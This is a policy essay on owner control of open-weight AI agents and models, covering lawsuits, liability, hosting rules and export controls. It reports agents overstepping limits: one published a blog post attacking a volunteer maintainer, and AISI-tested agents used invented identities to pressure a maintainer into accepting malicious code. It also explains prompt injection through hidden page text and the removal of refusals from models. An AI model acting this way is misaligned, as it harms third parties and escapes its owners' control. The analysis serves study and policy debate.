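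People aren't always harmed when an agent writes to them without disclosing that it is an AI. Secretaries have always written letters in their employers' names, and a dentist's receptionist loses nothing if an agent books the appointment. But a recipient loses something when she acts on the belief that she is dealing with a person, for example by spending an evening answering a stranger's questions. In 2025 the moderators of a Reddit debating forum revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had posted more than a thousand AI-written comments there under invented identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. California forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to make a sale or influence a vote, but the rule doesn't cover most personal messages. Concealment can also serve the public. EFF cites an experiment in which researchers wrote to thousands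 of Airbnb hosts as invented guests and found that hosts accepted fewer of those whose names suggested they were Black. The experiment would have been useless if the researchers had disclosed that the guests were invented.

The stand-in argument does not justify posting under many names, because an agent that stands in for its owner represents one person. If it posts under 200 names in favour of a new supermarket, councillors will think that 200 residents want one, and the owner had no right to give that impression by hand either. Sending many messages without pretending to be many people is different. American law lets a business email strangers in bulk if it identifies itself truthfully and lets them opt out.

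Training a model to refuse harmful tasks does little to limit how many page requests or forum posts an agent makes, because each one looks harmless by itself. Websites can control this better by limiting the number of requests or accounts, whether or not the model is trained to refuse.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

The stand-in argument reached an American appeals court in 2026. Amazon had sued Perplexity in November 2025 because Comet's assistant could log into customers' accounts and shop for them. EFF explains that Comet's browser and assistant run on the user's computer, while AI systems on Perplexity's servers determine what the assistant should do next. Only the browser communicates with Amazon, and the user's password stays on the user's machine.

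Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person", and concluded that the user accessed Amazon with its help. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers guilty of aiding a crime. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), earlier disputes often concerned whether access was authorised, but here the court asked whose access it was. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects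 Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

The decision comes close to endorsing the view that when an agent acts, its owner is the one acting, with the agent as his tool. But the judges ruled only on how the two hacking laws apply to the facts before them. They did not address whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, including negligence law, and they noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

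Someone who runs the whole agent at home has one advantage over Perplexity, which is that no company's server directs the agent. But his position is weaker in another way, because he is now plainly the person accessing the site. In 2016 the same court held a company liable for sending messages through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. An owner who ignores a similar demand could face the same claim.

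Amazon has since turned to contract law. In September it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity and blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, from its store. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent had violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, though Meta had said that Muse can't see passwords. Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reports that on 1 December a judge narrowed Amazon's suit against Perplexity but let its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

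If shops mainly use contracts to ban agents, an owner gets little protection from the argument that his agent stands in for him, because he agreed to the ban when he opened his account. Amazon has its own reasons to want a ban. It sells AI agents too, and Perplexity says Amazon dislikes shopping agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising.

### The agent that attacked a volunteer

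Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement to the program. The proposal was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh turned it down (Willison, 2026). He was following a policy requiring human contributors, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution*. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, which attacked him as prejudiced.

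The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that people install on their own machines to let a language model work with little supervision. Its owner came forward anonymously several days later and called the project a social experiment. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's account on The Shamblog, reproduces the owner's explanation. He had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, keep a blog about its work and manage its own reminders. When it reported a comment, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". He says he did not order the attack or read it before it appeared, and that his only reaction to the criticism was to tell the agent to be more professional. He left it running for six days afterwards.

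OpenClaw agents also take their character from a text file called a "soul". This agent's file called it a "scientific programming God", told it to hold strong opinions and push back against people who tried to intimidate it, and praised free speech. It told the agent not to be offensive or leak private information, then said, "Everything else is fair game." The standard OpenClaw file invites the agent to edit it. The owner said he didn't know when some of the combative lines had appeared, so the agent may have written them itself.

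Shambaugh, the target of the attack, estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published it by itself, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it. As evidence that the agent acted alone, he points to 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared faster than a person could have researched them. But nobody can verify anything the owner says, and one sentence of the owner's statement reads "I did tell it what to say", though he probably left out a "not".

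Uncensored models seem to have played no part. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the owner switched between AI models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. These were therefore apparently hosted models with their developers' limits in place, and Shambaugh found no sign of a jailbreak. The owner had isolated the agent on a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own accounts, which protected his own data but not Shambaugh. The case is evidence that developer limits can fail to stop harassment, but it doesn't show that removing them would have made things worse.

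### Unsanctioned actions in a British test

A government laboratory that kept full records provides better evidence that agents act without orders than an anonymous owner's word does. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

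Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but AISI hadn't told them to avoid it either. It had also deliberately given them open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence at a hard task. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task harder because it looked impossible to complete within its limits. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one connected episode. AISI can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that its targets were real.

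AISI's conditions were fairly similar to those of an agent at home, though AISI describes them as unlike those of public products. In both cases, no classifiers monitor the agent while it uses the internet. But AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic and shut everything down within an hour, and a household has no such staff. The strongest models that run on home computers are still weaker than the two involved, which makes an equally elaborate episode less likely for now.

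### Text that poses as the owner's order

An agent can also act against its owner's wishes because it mistakes someone else's instructions for his. Suppose he asks it to find a cheap boiler, and one shop has written on its page, in white text on a white background, that the owner also wants his last ten emails sent to a certain address. This is called prompt injection. It works because the model receives both the owner's request and the shop's line as text, and nothing in the words proves who wrote them.

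Browsers have dealt with a simpler form of this problem for decades. A page can display the words "delete all files" and nothing happens, because the browser treats the words as text to display and takes its commands from the user. An agent that reads the page and can also delete files lacks much of that separation between content and commands, so its owner loses part of the protection that the W3C expects user agents to provide.

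*Silent Egress* (2026) tested an attack of this kind on a small Qwen model that fits on an ordinary laptop. The paper argues that a model that followed instructions perfectly would carry out the injected ones exactly as written. This complicates owner sovereignty, because even a model that never refuses its owner must disregard instructions that other people write in his name.

Current models do not reliably resist prompt injection. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that injection succeeded in an average of 19.6% of attacked runs when a language model judged the results, and 15.4% when a simpler automatic rule did. Newer or larger models were not consistently safer. GPT-5 failed 26.3% of the time, GPT-5.4 12.6%, and the small GPT-5-Nano 8.4%. Attacks also made agents worse at their assigned tasks. Gemma 3 27B, which people can run at home, completed 72.5% of its tasks without an attack and 60.2% with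 one. In a public contest, attacks succeeded more often against some models than others. The more vulnerable models did not draw more attackers, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) concludes that the differences come from the models themselves.

An agent can ask its owner for clarification as a safeguard when a request is unclear, but *ASPI* (2026) found that this can make it more vulnerable to injected text. Several models that followed injected text in 0 to 2% of attempts while carrying out a task did so in 20 to 60% of attempts when the text arrived while they were seeking clarification. Perhaps a model that has just asked a question is more likely to treat the next thing it reads as the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed close to zero in both situations, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek were already more vulnerable while carrying out a task. Qwen is also one of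 the model families that people most often alter, so many owners start with a model that is poorly defended against injected text, even before anyone removes its refusals.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether removing refusals makes a model easier to hijack. There is reason to expect it would, since a cautious model may refuse an injected order to send passwords to a stranger, and an edit that suppresses refusal could remove that protection. But *Silent Egress* points out that injected text usually presents the theft as a routine part of the job, so the model sees nothing to refuse, and the edit would then make little difference. Removing refusals can also change a model's other dispositions, which could make hijacking easier or harder. Someone could settle the question fairly easily by running an original model and its abliterated copy through the same attacks. Fafuła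 made a similar comparison using stock predictions.

Until then, owners can protect themselves best with limits outside the model. They can give the agent its own email account, a spending cap and no access to files it doesn't need, and have the software ask for approval before every payment. This is consistent with the view of Teknium and colleagues, who want guardrails in the surrounding system. Most owners would probably welcome such limits, since they protect their money and leave them in charge of the settings.

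### Who answers for acts nobody ordered

The stand-in argument also seems to make owners responsible for the harm their agents do. If the law treats an owner as the person who visits Amazon when his agent does, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also treat the owner of the agent that attacked Shambaugh as the person who published the attack.

He can fairly reply that people answer for their choices and their carelessness, not for every malfunction. A driver whose brakes fail without warning isn't to blame for the crash. On this view, the question is whether he took reasonable care. The owner of crabby-rathbun gave an agent with a combative character its own blog, told it not to consult him, published whatever it wrote without reading it and left it running after it had attacked someone. That looks careless even if his statement is entirely true. By contrast, an owner who gives an agent £50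 and permission to buy from one shop has taken sensible precautions. If hidden text on the page makes the agent order the wrong kettle, the person who planted the text is far more to blame than she is. But an owner who removed a model's refusals himself is like a driver who disabled his own brakes, if one of those refusals would have prevented the harm.

Some wrongs, such as fraud, depend on what the wrongdoer intended, and it is unclear whether a model intends anything. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggest treating AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and judging them by objective standards rather than by a state of mind. Marks's *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* discusses their proposal alongside Balkin's earlier idea that online platforms should owe their users duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* would place a duty of loyalty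 on both the company that trains an agent's model and the one that offers the agent to users. Such duties protect the person an agent works for, so they would not have helped Shambaugh. They also fit a home agent badly, because the owner set it up himself and the developer whose weights he downloaded doesn't know he is using them.

A stricter rule would make owners liable for any harm their agents cause, however careful the owners were, as many legal systems do for people who keep dangerous animals. The owner benefits from the agent and decides how much freedom it has, while the victim has no say. But harmless uses would then carry an open-ended risk, and a cautious person might give up an agent that only sorts her calendar. A compromise would apply the strict rule to agents that publish or send messages to strangers without review, and ordinary negligence to the rest. Under any of these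 rules, a victim has to find the owner first. Shambaugh couldn't, and he still doesn't know the man's name. He learned what he knows about the owner because the owner chose to write publicly.

### Identifying agents

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues recommend that an agent carry a label telling the people and services it deals with that an AI is involved, and which one. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), they compare such labels to the identity numbers of individual aircraft. An investigator could use the label to find out whom to question after an incident, and anyone dealing with a malfunctioning agent could use it to find out whom to ask to shut it down.

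A company can label every agent it hosts, but an owner can delete the label from an agent running at home. Chan and colleagues recognise this difficulty and look to the services that agents use, which could turn away unlabelled agents. Amazon v. Perplexity shows how hard that would be. Every browser sends websites a short line of text, the user-agent string, that names the software. The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's decision not to identify its AI agent in that string as central to the dispute. An agent that drives an ordinary browser on its owner's computer looks much like the owner to a website. Humans can also pose as agents. Shambaugh cites an early study from Tsinghua University that attributed 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to humans.

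Owners have two good reasons to resist labels. The first is privacy. If an agent's identifier stayed the same from site to site, companies could link its visits to a bank, a clinic and a political forum into a record of its owner's life, which many people run models locally to avoid. The second is that sites could use labels to block agents. A shop that dislikes price comparison could turn away every agent that identified itself honestly, so only honest owners would lose access. Schoen made nearly the same complaint about remote attestation on personal computers.

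The privacy objection is stronger against some kinds of label than others. A label that says only that a message comes from an AI identifies no one. If an agent uses a different number on each site, and only a court can match those numbers to a name, they work like a car's licence plate, which lets the police trace a driver without telling passers-by who he is. In 2024, Steven Adler and colleagues proposed a credential that would let people prove to a website that they are a real person without saying which one. A site that accepted one account per credential could stop a single owner from posting as 200 residents without learning anyone's name.

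None of these designs resolves the complaint about blocking, whose merit depends on what the agent is doing. When it reads a public page, the site can count requests and slow down heavy visitors without knowing what they are, so a label adds little except a way to shut out competitors' tools. When it writes to a person, the label lets her decide how much time to give the message. An owner who wants his agent to hide from her that it is an AI is asking it to do more than stand in for him, because he would have had no such fact to hide if he had written the message himself.

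## Limits that could still bind an owner

Supporters of owner sovereignty have a practical argument that doesn't depend on theories of property or free speech. Anyone can remove the refusals from a downloaded model in minutes, so they bind only the people who leave them in place. A fraudster removes them or downloads a copy from someone who already has, while a novelist who has never heard of abliteration can't finish her chapter because the model refuses to help.

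This does show that a law requiring refusals in every open-weight model would do little against a determined criminal, and that a developer deciding whether to publish a dangerous model shouldn't count its refusals as protection. But refusals may still have some effect, because many people keep a program's defaults. If easy installation steers programmers towards Dolphin, as 10a Labs thinks, it probably keeps many other people on a cautious model.

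If an owner can remove a refusal in minutes, the complaint against it is also weaker, because the owner loses only that time, apart from anything else the edit changes in the model. Supporters of owner sovereignty can answer that the burden falls on owners who don't know how to remove the refusal, but those are also the only owners it could stop from doing harm.

Some limits apply even if the model never refuses a request. A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, a website can refuse to host the model, a court can punish its owner for what they do with it, and a government can restrict its release.

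### Knowledge left out of training

A refusal hides knowledge that the model still has, so an edit can expose it. With data filtering, the developer removes documents about a dangerous subject from the training text before training, so the finished model contains little knowledge of that subject.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on text without material related to biological weapons. The filtered models knew much less about that subject and did no worse on unrelated ones. The researchers then tried to teach the subject back with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, about the length of 2,000 books. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose makers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. An owner who wanted the knowledge back would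 have to collect the text and pay for the training, which is far more work than running Heretic.

However, the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt. A home agent that can search the web could therefore look up much of what its training left out, though it would probably understand it less well than a model trained on it.

Filtering can also achieve little. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had lowered a model's accuracy on questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing about a third of its advantage over guessing, which gives 25%. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford's *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026) reports a much larger effect from removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered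 model was as poor at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. They could still train it to refuse medical questions, which partly answers Ethayarajh's worry that a filtered model would be too naive to recognise misuse.

OpenAI left some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material out of the training data for its gpt-oss models. Before releasing them in August 2025, its researchers simulated an attacker by retraining gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, with web browsing for the biology tasks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the retrained model still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level, but slightly better at biology than other open-weight models of the time. OpenAI was testing its own product,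 but this kind of test measures what a hostile owner could do with a model rather than how the model behaves as shipped.

Filtering training data also makes a model less useful to honest owners. A biology student gets a worse tutor, and no setting will restore the missing knowledge. When Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for its image model Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, it also removed many ordinary pictures of people. Users complained, and the company loosened the filter within two weeks. Filtering suits narrow bodies of knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. It can't remove the ability to write a persuasive letter or find a bug without ruining the model for other users.

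Strict owner sovereignty doesn't rule out filtering training data. A model that was never taught virology can still do everything its owner asks as well as it can, just as an obedient employee may know no chemistry. Supporters can object that the developer has again decided what they may know, but that objection is about what developers owe the public, which owning a computer doesn't settle.

### What hosting sites agree to carry

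Most owners get altered models from a few websites, so those sites' rules can affect people who have never read a licence. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published in the newsletter Transformer, that Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model whose refusals have been removed wasn't necessarily designed for any of these purposes. In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on the site carried tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored".

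In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Other models advertised in similar ways stayed up, including one whose makers claim it wrote working ransomware in their tests. The company didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one and not the others. In September Anthropic had found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that in separate tests it complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed. Installing updates reduces the risk from known flaws, but many people don't install them.

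Hugging Face has also struggled to enforce clear rules. Its policy forbids sexual content made without the subject's consent. In June, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one user who had posted more than a dozen add-on files for making fake nude images of prominent people in and around politics. According to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, the European non-profit AI Forensics tested nine popular image-editing tools available on Hugging Face's own cloud service. Seven undressed the woman in a test picture on request. AI Forensics then posted a dummy tool that recorded requests and produced nothing. The tool received 1,081 requests in a week. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor. Only 3% of the tools AI Forensics audited checked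 their output.

The people who used those tools weren't owners, because everything ran on Hugging Face's machines. The company could have checked each picture there, but it can't check pictures that people make with a model they have downloaded. Hartford's principle supports checks on the company's servers, because the company owns them.

Stricter rules on downloads would probably have mixed effects. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Transformer that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he distinguished that from offering such models to everyone. Three accounts made about half of the repackaged copies that 10a Labs counted, so Hugging Face could cut the supply considerably by acting against a few accounts, though much of it would reappear elsewhere. Alibaba already publishes its Qwen models on ModelScope, its own Chinese hosting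 site, as well as on Hugging Face.

A ban would inconvenience owners and expose them to more risk, because a stranger's file on an obscure site is harder to trust. Anyone who already has a copy would keep it. Security testers would lose some useful tools and have nobody independent to appeal to if the host got a decision wrong.

### Punishing the use

Liability imposes no requirements on an owner in advance. Ordinary criminal law already covers fraud committed with a model, and some newer laws deal with AI directly. The Take It Down Act, an American law passed in 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. According to Transformer, making such an image is a crime in Britain and some American states even if it is never shared. As of June 2026, neither country had an explicit ban in force on distributing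 tools for making these images, though Britain had passed one.

A Wisconsin case shows where liability works and where it may not. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged a man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of obscene images of children. They allege he sent some to a fifteen-year-old boy on Instagram, which reported him. In February 2025 a judge relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* to dismiss the charge of possessing the images at home, but let the charges of producing and distributing them stand. The government appealed. An owner who kept such images to himself might well escape notice, and the judge's ruling would protect his possession of them at home.

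Civil claims are harder to assign, because several people may have had a chance to prevent the harm. In *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source project Drupal, describes what each party controls. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. A site such as Hugging Face controls security checks and access. Whoever builds the model into a product controls which tools and data it can reach, which actions need approval, and what the system records.

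On this view, an owner who connects a model to his email takes on the builder's responsibility, and if he also removes the model's refusals, he takes over part of the developer's. This is better than Cognitive Computations' claim that the user originates everything, because it leaves some blame with a developer who released a model without testing it. It also holds the person who published the altered copy responsible, though he may be anonymous, in another country and unable to pay damages.

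Honest owners lose very little if they are liable for what their AI does, although a careless one could get a large bill for something his agent did overnight. Liability deters people who expect to be caught, but it does little about irreversible harm or people who act on impulse.

### The 2026 dispute over release and export

A government could instead act before the weights reach the public. American officials discussed doing this to Chinese models in the summer of 2026, after the White House accused groups based mainly in China of copying American models by distillation (training one model on another's output). In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Sharma (2026) reports that officials were considering adding the developer Moonshot AI to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. They were also considering an executive order that would make American companies liable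 for hosting Chinese models.

Technology companies replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The signatories included Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, along with companies that serve home users, such as Ollama, LM Studio, Nous Research and Venice. Anthropic was not among them.

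The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition, and let organisations keep control of their data and what they build. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This is a sensible standard for fraud, where the police can count victims and respond, but a bad one for engineered viruses, because waiting for demonstrated harm would mean waiting for an epidemic.

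Many of the signatories sell the chips, servers or hosting that open models need. Their letter also supports less of owner sovereignty than its language of control suggests. They defend the freedom to release and alter models, but they never ask that a model obey whoever runs it.

An article in Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be "a terrible idea" but argues that the campaign went too far. It concludes that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels whether their models are open or closed. Other critics of restriction objected to the methods. Brookings, a Washington think tank, published an argument that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. The legal blog Truth on the Market published an argument that export controls miss their aims and have serious side effects.

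Lawfare's writers spent much of the autumn on whether restrictions could work. Sharma thinks a true ban on downloads may be unlawful, and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. One ordered DeepSeek's models off Pentagon systems within 30 days. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish, but thinks export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme. In November Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asked what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Doctorow's objection to policing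 what people run on their own computers would apply to any such ban.

In June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, Khawam writes, so it switched both off worldwide. Access to Fable returned on 1 July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. Unlike these hosted models, a model on the owner's own disk can't be switched off remotely, and for many businesses that is a stronger reason to own one than any complaint about refusals.

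China, which supplies many of the best open-weight models, may also restrict them. In October its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). The draft covers core technologies for models trained on important Chinese data. It also covers models that took 10^26 calculations to train, have two trillion or more parameters, or rank in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the size threshold. Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a laptop, has about one hundredth as many, though a high enough ranking could still bring a small model under the rules. The controls would reportedly exempt weights already published, and a ministry spokesperson promised that open-source releases would be cleared immediately on filing. An analyst told the South China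 Morning Post that it was unclear what this would mean in practice. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke argues that Beijing wants the proposal to show it could cut off the supply.

At the start of December 2026 the American federal government still had no rule against a private person downloading, altering or running an open-weight model. The other proposals stood as follows:

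- **Blacklisting Chinese developers:** the government had not done this by mid-October, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.
- **Testing before release:** an executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary process, and the section that did so does not authorise compulsory licensing.
- **Blocking unsafe releases:** Senate negotiators were considering this power, along with a duty of care for developers, but had published no text when Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described the talks in September. The bill would apply only to the most advanced models.
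- **New legislation in 2027:** Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and one of them, Lori Trahan, was rewriting a bill on frontier AI to add audits and wider incident reporting, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- **Export controls:** the Commerce Department formally rescinded a Biden-era rule, as reported in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That rule had covered the weights of the most advanced closed models and exempted open ones. Its replacement, which restricts access to chips, took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
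- **China's draft:** the public consultation was due to close on 15 November.

Most of these measures target developers, hosts or chip buyers. They could change which models an owner can download, but not what he may do with a model he already has.

### Four settlements

At present, developers usually ship a model with their full policy trained in, but anyone can remove it in practice. Some licences forbid this, and courts deal with the harms brought before them. Four simpler arrangements are possible.

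| Settlement | Who decides | What an owner loses | Harms that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No built-in limits, plus liability | The owner beforehand, courts afterwards | Nothing until he causes harm | Irreversible harm, culprits nobody can trace, acts on impulse |
| A short list of fixed refusals | Whoever writes the list | Help with a few subjects, some of it lawful | Fraud, harassment and anything else off the list |
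| Law-following | Legislatures and courts, as the developer understands them | Help with anything illegal, including under petty or unjust laws | Lawful cruelty, and harm done by bad laws |
| Full developer policy | The developer | Whatever the developer thinks dangerous or embarrassing | Misuse that looks innocent, and a few companies' influence over everyone's questions |

Under the last three, some people will also strip the limits out, unless data filtering leaves them nothing to uncover.

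The liability-based settlement is closest to Hartford's, and it treats honest owners best. How well it protects everyone else depends on how often the police can find the culprit. Its supporters could strengthen it by placing heavier duties on people who publish altered models or let agents write to strangers, since those activities affect people outside the owner's home.

Even people who sell or publish uncensored models tend to keep a short list of things a model should refuse. Nous Research and Abliteration AI both want refusals on child abuse and self-harm. The overlap suggests that a list could win wide agreement if it stayed short, but somebody would have to keep it short as each new scandal brought demands for another entry. Some refusals are also easier to back up than others. A developer can back up a refusal to help with biological weapons by filtering the training data. Filtering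 can't do the same for a refusal to make sexual images of a neighbour, because a small add-on file can teach an image model what it lacks.

Requiring a model to follow the law would let legislatures, rather than companies, set its limits, which many owners would prefer in principle. But laws vary from place to place, and a downloaded model can't check where it is. Suppose a gardener in Colorado asks how to grow a cannabis plant. State law allows it but federal law forbids it, and if the model asks which state he is in, he can lie. O'Keefe and colleagues are least sure of their proposal outside government, and that includes models on home computers.

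A full developer policy covers the most cases, including some that no list or statute anticipates, such as a husband asking for a report on his wife's day. It also restricts owners the most, and the worst of them will remove its protections. Owners can escape one company's policy by downloading another company's model, so the restriction is tolerable while many developers publish good models. It would become serious if export controls or the cost of training left only two or three such developers.

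These limits needn't be the same for every model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers of openness, based on a risk assessment of each one. A laptop model that adds little to what existing models can do might come with no limits except the law. If a model could guide a novice through making a virus, the assessment might rule out publishing its weights, so no one would own a copy.
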